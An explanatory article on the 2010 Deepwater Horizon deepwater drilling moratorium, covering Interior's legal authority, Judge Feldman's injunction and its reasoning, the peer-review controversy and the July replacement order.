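# The Deepwater Horizon Drilling Moratorium and Its Early Lifting

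## What did the government halt in May 2010, and on what authority?

The Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium was a six-month halt on new deepwater oil and gas drilling, which the United States Department of the Interior (Interior) ordered in late May 2010. It did not apply to production from finished wells. On 20 April, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had killed 11 workers and left a well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked the order on 22 June. Interior issued a replacement on 12 July and lifted it on 12 October, about seven weeks early.

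### Leases, permits and rigs

The federal government owns the seabed around the United States, except for a coastal strip that belongs to the states. The Interior Department leases it to oil companies under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act (OCSLA). In April 2010 the department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold the leases, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2010), the department's response to the first lawsuit against the moratorium, describes the process. MMS drew up a five-year programme of sales and auctioned the leases by sealed bid. A lease gave a company the exclusive right to explore one tract and produce from it, normally for five or ten years, but the company could not start drilling until MMS had approved an exploration plan and then a permit for each well.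 To get the permit, the company had to describe the well's design, its steel lining (the casing) and cement, and its equipment against blowouts. A company that found oil in paying quantities then filed a production plan.

An exploratory well shows whether a tract holds oil worth extracting, and a production well brings the oil up. Crews need a rig to drill either kind, but once they finish a production well, the rig can leave and the oil flows through fixed equipment. The main danger in drilling is a blowout, an uncontrolled surge of oil or gas up the hole. Crews control the pressure with heavy fluid, casing and cement. If these fail, the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the well, is meant to seal it. Some of the rams, called blind shear rams, have to cut through the drill pipe to close the hole.

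In water up to about 500 feet deep, a company can use a jack-up rig, which stands on the seabed on legs and has its blowout preventer at the surface, where the crew can reach it. Deeper water requires a floating rig, and the preventer normally sits on the seabed, accessible only to remotely operated vehicles.

In *Order and Reasons* (2010), the ruling that blocked the moratorium, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote that the Gulf had about 3,600 structures, which produced 31% of the country's oil and 11% of its marketed natural gas. He cited an estimated 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore operations. Of the active leases, 64% were in water deeper than 1,000 feet.

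The officials who halted deepwater drilling in May 2010 had been preparing to expand offshore drilling in March. On 31 March, three weeks before the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced a strategy under which his department would evaluate new offshore areas for exploration. The expansion was limited, as he had also cancelled lease sales in the Arctic and in Alaska's Bristol Bay. Salazar's *Safety Measures for Outer Continental Shelf Energy Development* (2010), his testimony to a Senate committee that June, still presented the strategy as a source of "order and certainty to industry and investors".

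### From the blowout to the notice of 30 May

On 20 April, a crew from the drilling contractor Transocean was preparing the "temporary abandonment" of a well in which BP had found oil, which meant sealing it so that the company could return later. The well was 52 miles from shore, in almost 5,000 feet of water. After an explosion, the rig burned for two days and sank, and the pipe connecting it to the well ruptured. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well, and oil flowed into the sea until 15 July. By late June, the authorities had closed nearly a third of the Gulf to fishing. When Interior issued its May orders, the well was still open and the department's investigators could not yet explain why the preventer had failed.

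On 30 April, according to the appeals judge Leslie Southwick in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), President Obama gave Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. Without waiting for the report, Salazar froze new drilling permits on 6 May until the review was complete, a date given in Petroleum News' *Interior puts halt on new offshore drilling permits* (2010). The freeze reached back to 20 April and covered "any new offshore drilling activity" at any water depth, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Meets with BP Officials and Engineers at Houston Command Center* (2010). The only exceptions were the two relief wells BP was drilling to intercept the blown-out well and plug it from below. The freeze was wider than the moratorium that followed but weaker, because a company that had its permit before 20 April could go on drilling,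 even in deep water.

Salazar delivered his review, the Interior Department's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010, the "Safety Report"), on 27 May. Along with a long list of technical measures, its executive summary recommended a six-month halt to permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs and an immediate stop to work on the 33 permitted wells that floating rigs were then drilling in the Gulf. Southwick observed that the six-month moratorium appeared in the summary but not in the body of the report. The summary also misstated what outside engineers had reviewed, which would badly hurt Interior's case in court. On the same day, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Calls for New Safety Measures for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, Salazar cancelled an August lease sale in the Gulf and a proposed sale off Virginia, and postponed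 Shell's proposal to drill up to five exploration wells in the Arctic. These decisions were separate from the moratorium, so ending it would not undo them.

The legal order came on 28 May in a one-page memorandum from Salazar to the director of MMS. Salazar found that drilling new deepwater wells "poses an unacceptable threat of serious and irreparable harm" to wildlife and to the marine, coastal and human environment, and that rigs needed additional safety equipment. Based on these findings, he suspended "all pending, current, or approved offshore drilling operations" on new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months, including wells that crews had already partly drilled. He also told MMS to process no new permit applications for new deepwater wells.

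The memorandum did not define "deepwater". On 30 May, MMS defined it as more than 500 feet in a notice to all holders and operators of federal offshore leases. Other descriptions were already in circulation. The body of the Safety Report emphasized the added risks of working beyond 1,000 feet, while its summary referred to floating rigs. The White House's *Secretary Salazar and Assistant to the President for Energy and Climate Change* (2010) had described to reporters a moratorium on "exploratory" drilling, which was narrower than the directive's "new deepwater wells". In practice, the 500-foot and floating-rig definitions cover much the same drilling, since companies must use floating rigs beyond 500 feet. But none of the May orders explained this, and when Interior rewrote the order in July, it defined the halt by drilling equipment and dropped the depth figure.

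### What stopped and what carried on

The Interior Department's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Safe, Six-Month Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) summarises the notice, which barred companies from starting deepwater wells or drilling branches from existing ones, whether to get round an obstruction or to reach a new target. With certain exceptions, MMS would not consider permits for such drilling for six months. Companies in the middle of a well had to make it safe at the next opportunity and then close or temporarily abandon it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had been preparing to temporarily abandon their well when it blew out, so stopping carried some risk, and Interior ordered extra safety checks while the rigs shut down. MMS wrote individually to the operators of the 33 wells. At least 19 companies besides BP were running deepwater rigs at the time.

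Production continued in both deep and shallow water, as did the maintenance, repair and closure of existing wells and work on BP's relief wells. The freeze of 6 May had also covered shallow-water drilling, but only briefly. On 8 June, in the Interior Department's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Implementation of Stronger Safety Requirements* (2010), Salazar confirmed that drilling in less than 500 feet of water could continue under new safety rules. A company's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with the regulations, a professional engineer had to certify the casing and cement of each new well, and an independent party had to verify that the blind shear rams could cut the pipe in use. Deepwater operators would have to meet the same rules before drilling again.

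Government lawyers told the court that the moratorium affected 33 sites out of some 3,600 structures, less than 1%. The percentage is correct, but the comparison is unfair because it sets wells still being drilled against platforms that were mostly producing. The moratorium also barred new wells for six months on all of the active leases in the Gulf's deep water, roughly 4,500 by Southwick's count. It affected very little of the oil being produced at the time, but it stopped nearly all the work of companies that drilled new deepwater wells or supplied the ships and crews. Much of the later argument over the moratorium's cost comes from people who had one or the other of these measures in mind.

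### The power to suspend

Interior relied on existing law. In OCSLA, Congress had told the Secretary to write regulations for suspending "any operation or activity" under a lease or permit where there is "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property, mineral deposits or the environment. The word "or" makes the test fairly loose, because a threat of serious harm is enough even if the harm is neither immediate nor irreparable. Interior's regulation, section 250.172 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the test and separately lets officials suspend work "when necessary for the installation of safety or environmental protection equipment". Salazar invoked both grounds, and his lawyers maintained that either was enough. A suspension could last up to five years, and Interior could end it at any time if the circumstances that justified it had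 passed.

The statute that grants this broad power has another main purpose. OCSLA declares the outer continental shelf a national reserve that the government should make available for "expeditious and orderly development", subject to environmental safeguards. The companies that sued, led by the vessel operator Hornbeck Offshore Services, argued that Salazar had failed to strike the balance this clause required. The Interior Department's lawyers gave two replies that were somewhat in tension. They said that a general statement of policy could not limit the specific power to suspend. They also said that Salazar had weighed development, since he left shallow water and existing production alone and used only six months of the five years open to him. Some senators wanted to rewrite the clause itself. An amendment in a committee report of the U.S. Senate (2010) described a shelf to be "managed"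 so as to minimise the impact of development, rather than "made available" for it.

Neither reply fully addresses the scope of the suspension. The Act and the regulation both refer to operations under a lease or a permit, wording that most naturally covers a fault on a particular rig. Salazar used it to stop every well of one type at once. Hornbeck argued that a six-month halt on all such drilling exceeded the power Congress had delegated. Southwick noted that the trial court did not rule on that argument, and no court in the case decided whether OCSLA permits a blanket suspension. The judge blocked the May directive because he found the reasons given for it inadequate.

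### Why Interior stopped the whole class

In May, Salazar gave a short explanation. He wanted time to put new safety requirements into effect and to let a presidential commission, which Obama had created on 21 May, finish its work. With oil still spreading and inquiries under way, he said, a pause was "needed, appropriate, and prudent". The government's lawyers made a fuller case on 16 June, when they filed their brief with sworn statements from Interior officials. Some of its arguments are stronger than others.

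One concerned equipment. The Safety Report traced the disaster to the loss of control over the well and the failure of the blowout preventer, and every floating rig depended on a preventer of the same general type. Until investigators knew why this one had failed, Interior could not say which of the others would work. It had some evidence that the problem extended beyond one rig. In one study it gave the court, the shear rams of three rigs out of six failed to cut their pipe samples at a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, and in a follow-up on 214 samples, 7.5% of the attempts below that pressure failed. These results support testing every preventer more strongly than they support drawing a line at 500 feet, since they concern the strength of the rams rather than the depth of the water.

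Interior based the moratorium's depth cutoff on the difference between jack-up and floating rigs. Its documents included a presentation from the Shallow Water Energy Security Coalition that listed the advantages of shallow-water rigs, including blowout preventers at the surface and long-proven methods of controlling a well. The coalition had an obvious interest in where Interior set the cutoff, but the engineering difference it described is real.

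The plaintiffs pointed out that MMS had inspected 29 deepwater rigs just after the explosion and found 27 of them in compliance. Interior answered that the inspectors had applied the old rules, whose adequacy was in doubt. This seems right, since a clean inspection shows little if the standard is too low. But the same reasoning would justify stopping any activity whose rules have come under suspicion, so it isn't enough to decide how much to stop or for how long.

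Interior's argument about spill response best fits a halt on deepwater drilling as a class, and it did not depend on what caused the accident. Ships, equipment and specialists from across the country were working on the BP spill, and Interior said a second deepwater blowout could overwhelm the response to the first. The hurricane season added to the danger because a storm surge could carry oil far inland. On this view, it hardly mattered whether a given rig was well run, because even a small chance of another blowout was unacceptable while nobody was free to deal with it. The Safety Report acknowledged that the rate of blowouts per well had not increased, which weakens every argument Interior made except this one. But this argument was also bound to weaken first, once BP had closed the well and the clean-up fleet could stand down.

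The length of the halt is harder to explain. It was to run from 30 May to the end of November, but Interior promised an interim rule on the more complicated safety measures within 120 days of 27 May, or by late September. The commission's report was due six months after its first meeting, which would be after the halt ended. Interior's lawyers defended the six months mainly by weighing the plaintiffs' "two fiscal quarters of decreased revenues" against the chance of another Deepwater Horizon. Their brief, submitted nine days after Hornbeck sued, gave much more reasoning than Salazar's order had.

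## Why did a federal court block the first order?

In the first lawsuit against the moratorium, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked it on 22 June 2010 with a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a measure while the case against it is undecided. He held that the companies suing would probably be able to show that Interior, in Salazar's short explanation, had not connected this particular halt to the facts it had gathered.

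### How the companies got into court

Hornbeck sued on 7 June. The Bollinger shipyards, the Bee Mar vessel companies and the Chouest group, which ran ships, shipyards and shore services, joined the suit two days later. Together they employed more than 11,875 people. They built, repaired and operated the vessels that supply deepwater rigs, but did not drill. On 18 June, five environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, entered the case on Interior's side. Feldman heard the arguments on 21 June and ruled the next day.

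Salazar had addressed his order to leaseholders, so it was unclear whether their suppliers could challenge it. To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the measure injures it and, under a further test, that its interest is of a kind the statute protects. In a footnote to its brief, the Interior Department called the suppliers' standing "questionable". It argued that their losses were contract disputes with their own customers, and that the suspension clause in OCSLA protects life, property, minerals and the environment rather than shipowners' income. Feldman did not discuss standing separately. He did find that some plaintiffs had already lost contracts because of the moratorium, which shows an injury but doesn't settle whether OCSLA protects suppliers. The suppliers could have pointed to the Act's policy of "expeditious and orderly development", which their business serves.

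Interior pressed harder on another procedural objection, that the companies had sued without giving advance notice. OCSLA normally requires anyone suing over a violation of the Act to give sworn written notice 60 days beforehand, and the Supreme Court had treated a nearly identical rule in another statute as mandatory. Waiting 60 days would have used up a third of the moratorium. Feldman held that the rule did not apply, because the companies wanted review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute under which courts review the final decisions of federal agencies. He followed appeals courts that had distinguished citizen suits under OCSLA, which enforce the Act against violators, from APA suits, which challenge how the Secretary carries out his own duties.

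Feldman added that the companies would have met the notice rule anyway. OCSLA allows an immediate suit after notice if a violation directly affects the plaintiff's legal interests, and Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, had written to the President and Salazar on 2 June to protest against the moratorium. This fallback argument is weak because a governor's letter is not a sworn notice from a shipping company, but Feldman did not need it if he was right about the APA.

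### The tests for an injunction

To get the injunction, the companies had to show a substantial likelihood of winning the case and a substantial threat of irreparable injury without it. They also had to show that this injury outweighed the harm an injunction would do to the government, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. Feldman found for them on all four points, but he spent most of his analysis on their likelihood of winning and relied on that conclusion to decide much of the rest.

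Under the APA, a court sets aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court reviews the agency's reasoning and may not substitute a choice it prefers. Feldman took the details of this test from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety rules. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or offers an explanation that is implausible or contradicts its evidence. The court should still uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can make out the agency's reasoning. The court must judge that reasoning on the record the agency had when it decided, not on arguments the agency's lawyers make later.

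Feldman applied this standard to the Safety Report, Salazar's memorandum and the notice of 30 May. He also considered some of the documents and sworn statements Interior had submitted, although it had not yet filed the complete record. He wrote that he could not "divine or fathom" a relationship between the findings and the "immense scope of the moratorium".

### What Feldman found wrong with the order

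The depth limit was the most obvious fault. The notice set it at 500 feet, but Feldman could not find that figure anywhere in the body of the Safety Report, where the shallowest category in the maps and tables was "less than 1000 feet". The mismatch hurt Interior less than it might seem, because the report's summary had named floating rigs, and Feldman accepted that companies must use them beyond 500 feet. A judge willing to tolerate some lack of clarity could have followed the reasoning from floating rigs to the 500-foot limit.

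Feldman overstated the problem when he complained that Interior had given no timetable for the new safety measures, because Interior had set itself 120 days to issue an interim rule. He had better grounds for writing that the report did not explain how long the measures would take to put into effect. Salazar had not tied the six months to the date of the rule or to the time rigs would need to install new equipment.

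Feldman also found no analysis of the danger from the 33 rigs that Interior had stopped. He wrote that the report covered "Deepwater Horizon and BP only. None others." He conceded that the rigs' mostly clean inspections might mean little if the regulations were inadequate or if MMS was corrupt or incompetent, as the environmental groups argued. Even so, he thought Interior should have considered the other operators' safety records. In support, he cited the Safety Report as counting only about three blowouts from 1969 until Deepwater Horizon, all outside the Gulf. That count is doubtful because Mexico's Ixtoc well, which blew out in 1979 and caused one of the largest oil spills on record, was in the southern Gulf.

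Interior's best evidence about other rigs came from the shear-ram tests. The rams failed on three of six rigs in the first tests and in 7.5% of attempts in the larger follow-up. Feldman called it "incomprehensible" how these results could show that the equipment did not work consistently at 500 feet. He also questioned whether it was rational to conclude that all parts were flawed because some were. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked, and he raised the same question about oil tankers, trains and mines.

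He was right about depth, which the tests did not address. His broader objection is less convincing. The testers tried several rams rather than generalizing from a single defect, and half of the first group failed. That is relevant to whether crews on other rigs could rely on their rams as a last line of defence. But six rigs is a small sample, and Interior could not tell from the results which of the 33 rigs then at work had rams that would fail.

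Feldman also saw no sign that Interior had considered alternatives, such as suspending each rig individually until it complied with the new rules. The regulation allowed it to suspend "all or any part of a lease or unit area". In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had ruled against an agency for ignoring an obvious alternative, and Feldman wrote that this reasoning "resonates in this dispute".

Interior replied that it had spared shallow water and existing production, but this doesn't show that anyone had considered stopping only the rigs that failed a test. By Feldman's account, the Interior draft that outside engineers reviewed recommended a six-month halt only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Officials then widened the halt without explaining why the narrower one would be inadequate.

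### Harm to the companies and to the public

The companies' evidence of irreparable injury was weaker than their case against Interior's reasoning. Courts do not normally treat a financial loss as irreparable if money can compensate for it later. One of Hornbeck's customers had announced that it would end its contract, and three Bollinger vessels had lost theirs, and two of them had not found other work. Hornbeck also predicted that without work in the Gulf, it would send ships abroad and register them under foreign flags, and that the ships would permanently lose their privileges under the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels.

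The Interior Department responded by citing what Hornbeck had told investors. In a filing of 4 June, three days before it sued, Hornbeck reported that only 21 of its 55 newer offshore vessels were supporting deepwater drilling in the Gulf. Nine of these had fixed-term charters, which the company did not believe customers could validly cancel because of the moratorium. Another five were working on the oil spill. Hornbeck also said it expected to have enough cash for the rest of the year and was "reasonably optimistic" about finding other business.

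Feldman did not mention the filing, which is good evidence that Hornbeck, at least, could have survived until a full trial. He wrote that some contracts had already suffered and that it was "only a matter of time" before the companies lost more business. He also counted harm to people outside the case, including lost jobs, lost energy supplies and rigs leaving for other countries. A better argument for calling the losses irreparable, which he did not make, is that a company that wins under the APA cannot recover money damages from the government.

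Feldman dealt with the remaining tests in one paragraph. He wrote that a suspension based on "a rational interpretation of the evidence" could outweigh the harm to the companies and the public, but an invalid one could not justify the "immeasurable effect" on the region and on domestic energy. This reasoning makes the balance of harms depend almost entirely on the companies' chance of winning. The tests are separate because a badly explained order may still be preventing serious harm. Feldman never estimated the harm from a second blowout or weighed it against the companies' losses, though the first well was still pouring oil into the Gulf.

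### The peer-review sentence

In the summary of the Safety Report, Interior had written that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had "peer-reviewed" its recommendations. This sentence came directly after the recommendation to stop drilling on the 33 wells, but the experts had reviewed the technical safety measures, not the moratorium. Around 1 June, five of them and three other reviewers wrote to Jindal and Louisiana's senators to object. The House Committee on Natural Resources' *Holding Interior Watchdog Accountable* (2013) quotes their view that a blanket moratorium "will not measurably reduce risk further" and might do the economy more lasting damage than the spill. Interior apologised to them within days, and Salazar later apologised by telephone and in person.

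The sentence made Feldman doubt the "probity" of the process. Interior's lawyers tried to separate the report's findings, which the experts accepted, from the moratorium, which they did not. Feldman wrote that this "hair-splitting explanation abuses reason, common sense, and the text at issue". The misstatement was not a separate legal ground for the injunction, and the lawyers correctly pointed out that the Secretary could make the decision without the experts' consent. But Interior was asking the court to trust its technical judgement just after misdescribing the support for it.

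Two Louisiana Republicans, Senator David Vitter and Representative Steve Scalise, asked the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General to investigate. Its report, *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), came out in November, after the moratorium had ended, and traces the error to a few hours of editing. Steve Black, the Salazar adviser in charge of the Safety Report, held a last conference call with the reviewers about a draft. Salazar then took the moratorium proposal to Obama, who wanted to "sleep on" it, so Salazar told Black to prepare one summary with the moratorium and one without.

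At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Black sent a draft to the staff of Carol Browner, Obama's adviser on energy and climate. The draft described the moratorium on the first page and put the peer-review sentence on the second, right after the list of safety measures that the experts had actually reviewed. At 2:13 a.m., a member of Browner's staff returned two edited versions. In both, the sentence followed the description of the moratorium. Black read the result and did not object. He later said it had not occurred to him that anyone would misread it. Interior published the report that day without sending the final summary through its usual internal sign-off.

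Accounts differ on how much the reviewers had heard about a moratorium. Black recalled some discussion with them about its possible "parameters". His assistant said nobody discussed the six-month halt on the final call, and a reviewer from the University of California said the proposal had not come up before publication. All three agreed that the experts had not reviewed the moratorium Interior announced.

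The Inspector General's office concluded that the White House edit had "led to the implication" that the experts had reviewed the moratorium, but it did not determine whether anyone had intended this. Every Interior official interviewed denied any such intention. The three reviewers interviewed were inclined to accept the explanation that it was a mistake, though one added that he did not know. The office made no finding on whether the moratorium was justified.

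People on both sides overstated the inspector general's findings. Salazar wrote that the investigation confirmed there had been no wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading* (2010) reported that investigators had found Interior did not intend to mislead, when they had only recorded the officials' denials. In May 2011, Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, clarified in a letter to Congress that her office had been "unable to independently conclude" whether the implication was intentional. The Christian Science Monitor's *A combustible mix for White House* quotes her earlier finding that Interior "has not definitely" violated the Information Quality Act, which concerns the accuracy of information that agencies publish, and that it appeared to have put the matter right with the experts.

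The House committee's Republican staff argued that Kendall had kept the investigation too narrow. Their report is partisan, and the committee did not formally adopt it, but it quotes internal emails relevant to what the investigators could know. The investigators did not interview Joe Aldy, one of the White House officials who had edited the summary. They relied on Black to supply his own emails, and Kendall removed the draft's statement that they could not verify that the set was complete. She was also serving with two political appointees on an Interior board on offshore safety at the time.

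The lead investigator, Richard Larrabee, wrote in November that he believed the edit was intentional and the work of "an overzealous staffer". His September assessment, that only interviews with White House staff could settle the question, is more reliable because he never got those interviews. The acting inspector general confirmed in a letter to the committee (Kendall, 2012) that her office had received no new evidence and had not investigated further. The timing of the emails fits a rushed edit but doesn't rule out a deliberate one.

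### Was the ruling right?

Interior's main legal defence was that courts should give an agency more leeway in an emergency. Its brief cited an appeals court that had upheld an interim Department of Agriculture rule because the department was acting in an emergency, even though it had not clearly stated the rule's basis. Other judges had accepted incomplete studies from agencies that were short of time. Interior also argued that the law did not require a formal statement of reasons if the court could find them in the record, which Interior was still compiling. Feldman can fairly be criticised for not discussing these emergency cases and for making a decision with such large consequences before he had the full record.

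The emergency explains Interior's thin evidence better than its failure to give reasons. Interior could not have known in May why the blowout preventer had failed, and no court could reasonably have demanded that it know. But it knew what other measures it could take. The rigs with permits kept drilling for more than five weeks after the explosion while officials wrote a detailed report on safety equipment. The officials could have added a page explaining why they would not let each rig resume once it had passed new tests. An agency that must give its reasons when it decides has to compare its options then. If its lawyers supply the reasons afterwards, they only have to defend the option it chose.

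Aviation regulators do sometimes ground every aircraft of one type after a crash, which answers Feldman's question about airplanes. Interior had similarly stopped only floating rigs, which depended on the same general type of blowout preventer. When a shared part may have failed for unknown reasons, halting the whole type can be sensible even if most of the machines are sound. But the comparison also helps the companies, because a grounding is easiest to defend when the regulator identifies the suspect part and states what an operator must do to fly again. Salazar's order set a period of six months, so a rig that met every new safety requirement in August would still have had to wait until the end of November.

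The ruling can also be criticized for neglecting the statute's protective purpose. Feldman faulted the moratorium for assuming that all the rigs presented "an imminent danger", a stricter test than OCSLA sets. He mentioned Interior's second ground, the installation of safety equipment, but focused mostly on the threat of harm.

The judge's most serious omission was a proper answer to Interior's argument that a second blowout could overwhelm the spill response. That argument applied to well-run rigs as much as to badly run ones, so it answers his complaint that Interior had not examined the 33 rigs individually. He gave it one sentence and a footnote, in which he called Interior's statement that the disaster was "commanding" its resources a "disturbing admission". He might have rejected the argument because Salazar's memorandum did not make it, but he didn't say so.

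Feldman therefore had good reason to find that Interior had not justified so broad a halt, but much less reason to conclude that it should end at once. He left Interior free to issue a better-justified suspension, since he accepted that a rational one could outweigh the economic harm. But his order removed the only legal barrier to drilling on the 33 wells while the response fleet was still fully occupied.

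### The judge's shares

Reporters soon examined Feldman's own investments. The Associated Press (2010) found that he had reported less than $15,000 of stock in Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon, for 2008. According to CBS News, he had since sold it, and his report for 2009 listed eight energy-related investments, down from as many as 16 in 2008. JURIST's *Federal judge refuses to withdraw from drilling ban case* (2010) lists five companies for 2008, counting only those with direct or indirect links to offshore drilling.

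Feldman's most important stock holding was Exxon Mobil, because he still owned it when he heard the case. Exxon was not a party, but it had one of the 33 rigs. According to a statement from his chambers, reported in the Associated Press' *Judge says he learned he owned Exxon stock*, Feldman discovered the shares several hours after the hearing and told his broker to sell them when the market opened the next morning. A Washington Post article, quoted in emptywheel's *Judicial ethics in the Gulf* (2010), puts the discovery at 9:45 p.m. on 21 June and the sale less than five hours before the ruling. However, the Wall Street Journal, quoted in ThinkProgress' *Judge who ruled against moratorium owned stock in Exxon*, reported a letter in which Feldman said the sale took place before the opening of a hearing in the case, which doesn't fit because the hearing had taken place the day before the sale.

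On 2 July, the environmental groups asked Feldman to step down from the case. Courthouse News lists Salazar among those making the request, but the judge's order attributes it only to the groups that had intervened. On 15 July, six Democratic senators sent a letter asking the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to investigate Feldman's refusal. They argued that the sale suggested he had recognised a conflict (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Senators Seek "Independent Investigation" of Judge's Refusal to Recuse Himself*, 2010).

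In the one-page *Order*, Feldman (2010) rejected the groups' request the next day, calling it "without merit" and citing a single precedent, *In re Placid Oil*. In that 1986 case, the regional appeals court had refused to require judges to withdraw whenever they own stock in a company from the same industry as one of the parties. The precedent covers his other energy shares fairly well. Exxon is a closer case because the moratorium had stopped one of its rigs, and Feldman did not explain in the order why that made no difference. One rig mattered little to a company of Exxon's size, so he had little to gain from blocking the moratorium. But under federal law, judges should keep informed about their investments, and he could have checked for Exxon shares before he heard the case.

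## How did the moratorium continue after the injunction?

The injunction of 22 June 2010 left deepwater companies legally free to drill, but none did. Within hours, Interior told the industry that it would issue a replacement order. The new order, issued on 12 July, stopped the same rigs until the same date as the original. Hornbeck and the other plaintiffs won most of the rulings that summer but did not get any wells restarted.

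### Twenty days without an order

On the day of the ruling, Salazar said the moratorium "was and is the right decision". He said the government would appeal and promised a new order "in the coming days". Southwick lists steps that Interior took to comply with the ruling. It wrote to the operators of the 33 wells that neither the May directive nor the notice of 30 May "has legal effect on your operations at this time". On 23 June, it told its employees not to enforce either document until Salazar gave further orders. It did not write to the other leaseholders, although it had sent them the notice of 30 May.

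At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 23 June, Senator Lamar Alexander asked Salazar whether he planned a new moratorium on exploration in more than 500 feet of water. Salazar replied, "The answer to that is yes." He also described the moratorium as "in place", though the court had just forbidden his department to enforce it. Interior later called the phrase a misstatement at worst. Hornbeck asked Feldman to enforce the injunction, but Feldman denied the request as premature on 24 June, according to Hornbeck Offshore Services' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Recovery of Attorney's Fees*.

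On 28 June, Salazar and other senior officials met industry representatives in Washington. When someone asked whether deepwater drilling could resume, given the injunction, an assistant secretary answered that the department intended "to issue a second moratorium", according to a sworn statement by James Noe, general counsel of the drilling company Hercules Offshore and director of a coalition of shallow-water drillers. Noe took the answer as a signal that companies should not spend money on restarting. Because he spoke for shallow-water firms, his statement is not direct evidence of why deepwater operators made their decisions, but Interior did not dispute what he reported.

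Feldman called it "undisputed" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons* (2011) that deepwater drilling did not resume after his injunction. Interior was asking the appeals court to suspend the injunction and needed to show that drilling was imminent, so it would have had good reason to point to a working rig if there had been one.

Operators had reason to wait. To restart, an operator would have had to bring back crews and supply vessels and reopen a well it had just made safe, then stop at the next safe point and close the well again when the new order came. Restarting was worth the expense only if the crew could finish a useful stage of the well first, and Salazar controlled how long they had. An operator that needed a new permit also had to get it from the department that was about to forbid the drilling.

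Besides facing Salazar's warnings, deepwater operators had to satisfy the safety notice of 8 June. Pearson and Shaw (2010), in *Secretary of the Interior Lifts Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, list its requirements, which included an independent inspection of the blowout preventer and confirmation that it suited both the rig and the well. These requirements would probably have kept some rigs idle for those 20 days even if Salazar had said nothing, but the evidence does not show how many.

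Interior also requested a stay, an order suspending the injunction during the appeal. Feldman refused, and on 8 July a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, also refused, by two votes to one. *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (Drew, 2010) quotes the panel's reason, that Salazar had not shown "any likelihood that drilling activities will be resumed pending appeal". The law firm Jackson Walker (2010) noted that the judges invited him to seek emergency relief if drilling started or was about to, and put the appeal on a fast schedule. Interior's warnings had helped keep the rigs idle, which weakened its case for a stay but also meant that it hardly needed one.

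### The July directive

Salazar issued the replacement four days later. His *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) was 22 pages long, compared with one page for the May version. It dropped the 500-foot limit and instead covered, until 30 November, any well in the Gulf and the Pacific drilled with a blowout preventer on the seabed, or with a surface preventer on a floating facility. It again exempted production and BP's relief wells.

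Michael Bromwich made the engineering case for the new wording as director of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which had replaced MMS in June. In *Options regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Bromwich (2010) explained that seabed preventers have more complex controls and are extremely difficult to repair while attached to a well. A surface preventer on a floating facility carries a different risk because the high-pressure pipe between the facility and the seabed is exposed to moving water, and if it breaks, oil can escape below the preventer.

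Salazar gave three purposes for the halt and said that each alone would justify it. One was to gather evidence about the cause of the disaster while his department put new safety measures into effect. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer was still on the seabed, so investigators could not examine it. But stricter tests on the preventers for BP's two relief wells had found faults in both, including one in a "deadman" system, which should close a well automatically if the preventer loses hydraulic supply and signals from the rig. Bromwich added that a very small number of companies made almost all such preventers.

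This answered Feldman's question about condemning all airplanes better than the shear-ram tests had, because it showed that rigs could have faults that the usual checks had missed. But it also supported the moratorium's opponents. BP's crews fixed the faults and the preventers passed their tests, which suggests that Interior could have tested and released rigs one at a time.

The halt was also meant to give the industry time to work out how to stop a deepwater blowout. BP had failed to do so in more than 80 days. It had lowered a containment dome over the leak, but icy hydrates formed inside and made the dome float. It had then pumped in heavy drilling mud, which also failed. Oil executives had admitted to Congress that the industry was unprepared. Salazar wanted workable plans before drilling resumed, but he did not insist that companies build all the necessary equipment by then.

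Salazar's remaining purpose was to make sure that ships and crews would be available for another spill. Interior's lawyers had made this argument in June, but he now included it in the order itself, with figures. In March, BP had claimed it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by 5 July its skimming had averaged the equivalent of less than 900 barrels a day. When Tropical Storm Alex crossed the Gulf, rough seas forced all 510 skimmers back to shore, even though the storm passed far from the well.

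Salazar also gave three reasons for the end date. Operators would need time to meet the interim rules due in late September, technical groups advising the department had until late November to report, and the hurricane season ended on 30 November. These considerations are reasonable, but he had kept the date he chose in May, and one of his own forecasts supported an earlier one. He expected BP to contain or kill the well by about mid-August, after which the response fleet could begin to stand down.

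Salazar answered Feldman's complaint about alternatives by setting out the options he had rejected. He would not let all permitted drilling resume under the June safety notice, because the notice did not contain every measure in the Safety Report and might not address whatever had caused the blowout. He also rejected industry proposals to allow lower-risk drilling, such as wells into known reservoirs, though he exempted disposal wells, which were on the industry's list.

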